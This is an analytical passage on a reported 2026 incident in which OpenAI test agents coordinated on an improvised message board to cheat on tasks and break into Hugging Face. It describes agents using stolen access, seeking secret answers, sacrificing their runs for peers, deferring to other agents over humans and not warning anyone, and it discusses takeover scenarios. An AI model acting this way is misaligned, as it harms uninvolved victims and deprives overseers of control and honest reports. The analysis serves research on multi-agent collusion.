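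Some customs spread from agent to agent. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently without having seen the first, and others copied it. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and took up signing too. Such habits can pass between instances without any change to their weights, just as prompts and saved notes can.

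The agents made a few explicit deals. One offered to watch another's file in return for the same, and the other agreed. But such trades were a very small part of what happened on the board. Agents mostly gave information away without asking for anything, and the investigators did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Agents that risked their own task

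An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it normally couldn't learn anything about the scoring. Some agents therefore agreed to submit in a way that would send information back to the others, or to try an experiment that would probably ruin their own task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left.

Recruiters also approached agents that had seen the secret answer to their task by cheating. These agents believed they were "poisoned", meaning that the scoring would disqualify them. One still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. After others urged it on, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". The agent wrote that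 its gut was against taking part but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators could not confirm this.

Some of these experiments ended agents' runs. One agent agreed to a test that might crash it and promised to report back. Its transcript stops right afterwards, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

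How much an agent had to care about others to volunteer depends on what it thought it was giving up. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of passing its own task, and its sacrifice would raise the chance of each of $n$ other agents by $d$. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction $w$ of its own, it should volunteer when

$$w\,n\,d > p$$

If the information would raise the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each, it would produce three more passes on average ($nd = 3$). To justify giving up its own chance, an agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than a fifth of its own, while a poisoned agent that put its chance at 3% would have to value it at just over a hundredth. The sacrifices by poisoned agents therefore suggest some concern for others, or some willingness to obey them, but they are weak evidence of strong altruism.

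The poisoned agents also misjudged how much they were giving up. OpenAI wasn't checking how they had got their answers, so they could have passed just by submitting the ones they had. They had taken the idea of a check from a paper about the test and repeated it to one another. They seemed to be sacrificing almost nothing, but some of them may have failed as a result when they would otherwise have passed.

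### Agents that held back

The agent that first suggested sending back information about the scoring prepared an ambitious experiment as its own contribution, but deleted it minutes before submitting. By then, it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. Unlike the poisoned agents, it expected to pass, so it had much more to lose.

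Others held back on ethical grounds. One agent saw that another was probably uploading harmful data to Hugging Face, called this malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using its stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. An agent that had apparently played a leading part in the attack vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The rules that helped the agents organise the attack could also restrain it, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference.

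Agents also got in each other's way. One found that someone had changed its files even though it had asked others to hold off, and wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Another considered keeping a method to itself until it had read what it wanted, partly to keep the other agents away.

### Why they cooperated

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol list the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several, and nobody had time to check the results closely:

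| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they had divided it up | 25 |
| To restart the program under test | 25 |
| To help peers or the group, or return a favour | 21 |

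A shared obstacle explains much of this. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the discussion on the board. A general way to cheat would have helped every agent that was stuck, and one agent's passing did not prevent another from passing. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, copies competed for six places. But a shared obstacle doesn't explain why an agent would end its own run to get information it could no longer use.

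A general inclination to help "peers" fits the sacrifices better. One agent, preparing to send information it would never see, called this altruistic in its reasoning. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason to join the attack, but most of them also expected to benefit from it, so we can infer little from the count about what they would do if helping others meant a sacrifice.

Likeness between copies clearly helped them understand each other. Agents often immediately understood messages so compressed that the investigators would have expected them to need more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. It is much less clear that they were loyal to each other *because* they were copies. In the reasoning that the investigators quote, agents mention fairness, commitments and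 the value of information, but not shared weights. The report doesn't compare how agents treated copies with how they treated agents running on the other model. Researchers could test this by putting agents from several companies on one board and counting who helps whom.

There is also little sign of Hofstadter's reasoning, in which a player cooperates because it expects its partner to make the same choice. A recruiter that asks for a sacrifice faces a different choice from the agent that makes it.

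Training may have taught the agents to work together. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some training and testing. One researcher suggested to the investigators that this could explain why the agents took on jobs from the board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four causes of the incident. Some apparent altruism may therefore have been obedience. The agent that tried to delay its sacrifice had first written, "We should obey collective."

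The agents may also have learned to use message boards during training. Wijk and colleagues cite a talk in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If OpenAI rewarded each agent for its own result, training would favour reading the messages, because agents that read them would do better. It would not directly favour sacrifice, because an agent that ruins its own task gets no reward. If OpenAI rewarded whole teams, training could favour both. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the report, so outsiders can't tell which kind of reward it used. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the habit isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

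The agents probably did most of their sharing because they faced the same obstacle, while they made sacrifices out of obedience and a mild concern for their peers. Being copies made cooperation easier but may not have caused it.

### Survival and expansion

None of the seven reasons for joining the attack was to stay in operation. The board's founder gave its work to a successor, and volunteers ended their runs to benefit others. One agent went ahead after a coordinator told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath", which here meant losing any chance of completing its task. Agents saved copies of their notes so that they could continue the job after a crash. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, the agents that the investigators quote decided to wait or told the board they had lost access.

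This is only moderate evidence against the idea that such systems want survival above all. Each run was going to end anyway, so these agents had little future to protect. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for particular behaviours, but none was for self-preservation. We also can't infer how the same model would react if somebody threatened to delete its weights.

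The agents did expand. They gained access to more machines and accounts, and 66 of the 100 wanted shared infrastructure or login details. One reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its "peer community". Omohundro's argument predicts this, since access to more systems helps with many tasks. The agents apparently didn't want power for its own sake, but that didn't reduce the harm to their victims.

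### Loyalty inside and harm outside

Agents that worried about being fair to one another were at the same time breaking into an uninvolved company. They often recognised that this was outside their task. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Seeing other agents take part seems to have made the attack easier to justify.

The search for agents that considered warning a human found between three and six, and none of them did so. Some said that it wasn't their task or that they saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the board, as if it were the proper authority. In the peer-preservation experiments, models had already disobeyed people to protect another model. In both cases, cooperation among AIs reduced their cooperation with humans.

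Shulman predicted in 2010 that copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group could be dangerous to outsiders. These agents were much less united than the superorganisms he described, since each still had its own task and some refused to give it up. Even so, hundreds of them joined an attack without being perfectly loyal to the group.

### How people have read the incident

Mother Jones quotes two researchers who emphasise how social the agents were. Andrew Hall, who works at Anthropic, was struck that they put the group's efforts above individual goals, even to the point of "rational sacrifice". David Rein of METR, who didn't work on the report, says OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its systems. The agents did have specialised jobs, rules and reputations to protect, but their society lasted only a few days. It shrank quickly early on 12 July, when many runs stopped at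 once, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) writes that the events matched old predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. He thinks people would have dismissed them as too neat in a story, partly because the AIs did "strange decision-theoretic" things that nobody had trained them to do. The sacrifices look less strange if the agents thought they had almost nothing to lose. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as "not so surprised", because developers increasingly build agents to work together. His own company hosts shared message boards for them.

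Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. Mother Jones reports that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She isn't sure there will be another warning in time. She worries that more capable agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, bring later models into it, and gradually gain control of the company's work.

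The 50% is an impression rather than a measurement, and the agents lacked some of what her scenario requires. They wanted to pass a test that would soon be over, and they rarely tried to hide from people. But the incident supports part of her case. Agents passed work to their successors, newcomers joined within hours, and agents that started without a common plan soon followed one. If later agents had a goal that outlasted their runs, they could use the same methods to keep pursuing it after any one of them had stopped.

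There is also evidence of similar cooperation that did not involve such an attack. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old, little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed research task and used the wiki to pool their answers, although OpenAI had intended them to read the internet but not write to it. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers have only the posts, not the agents' private reasoning, so it is harder to judge whether the agents cared about their peers or just found sharing answers useful.
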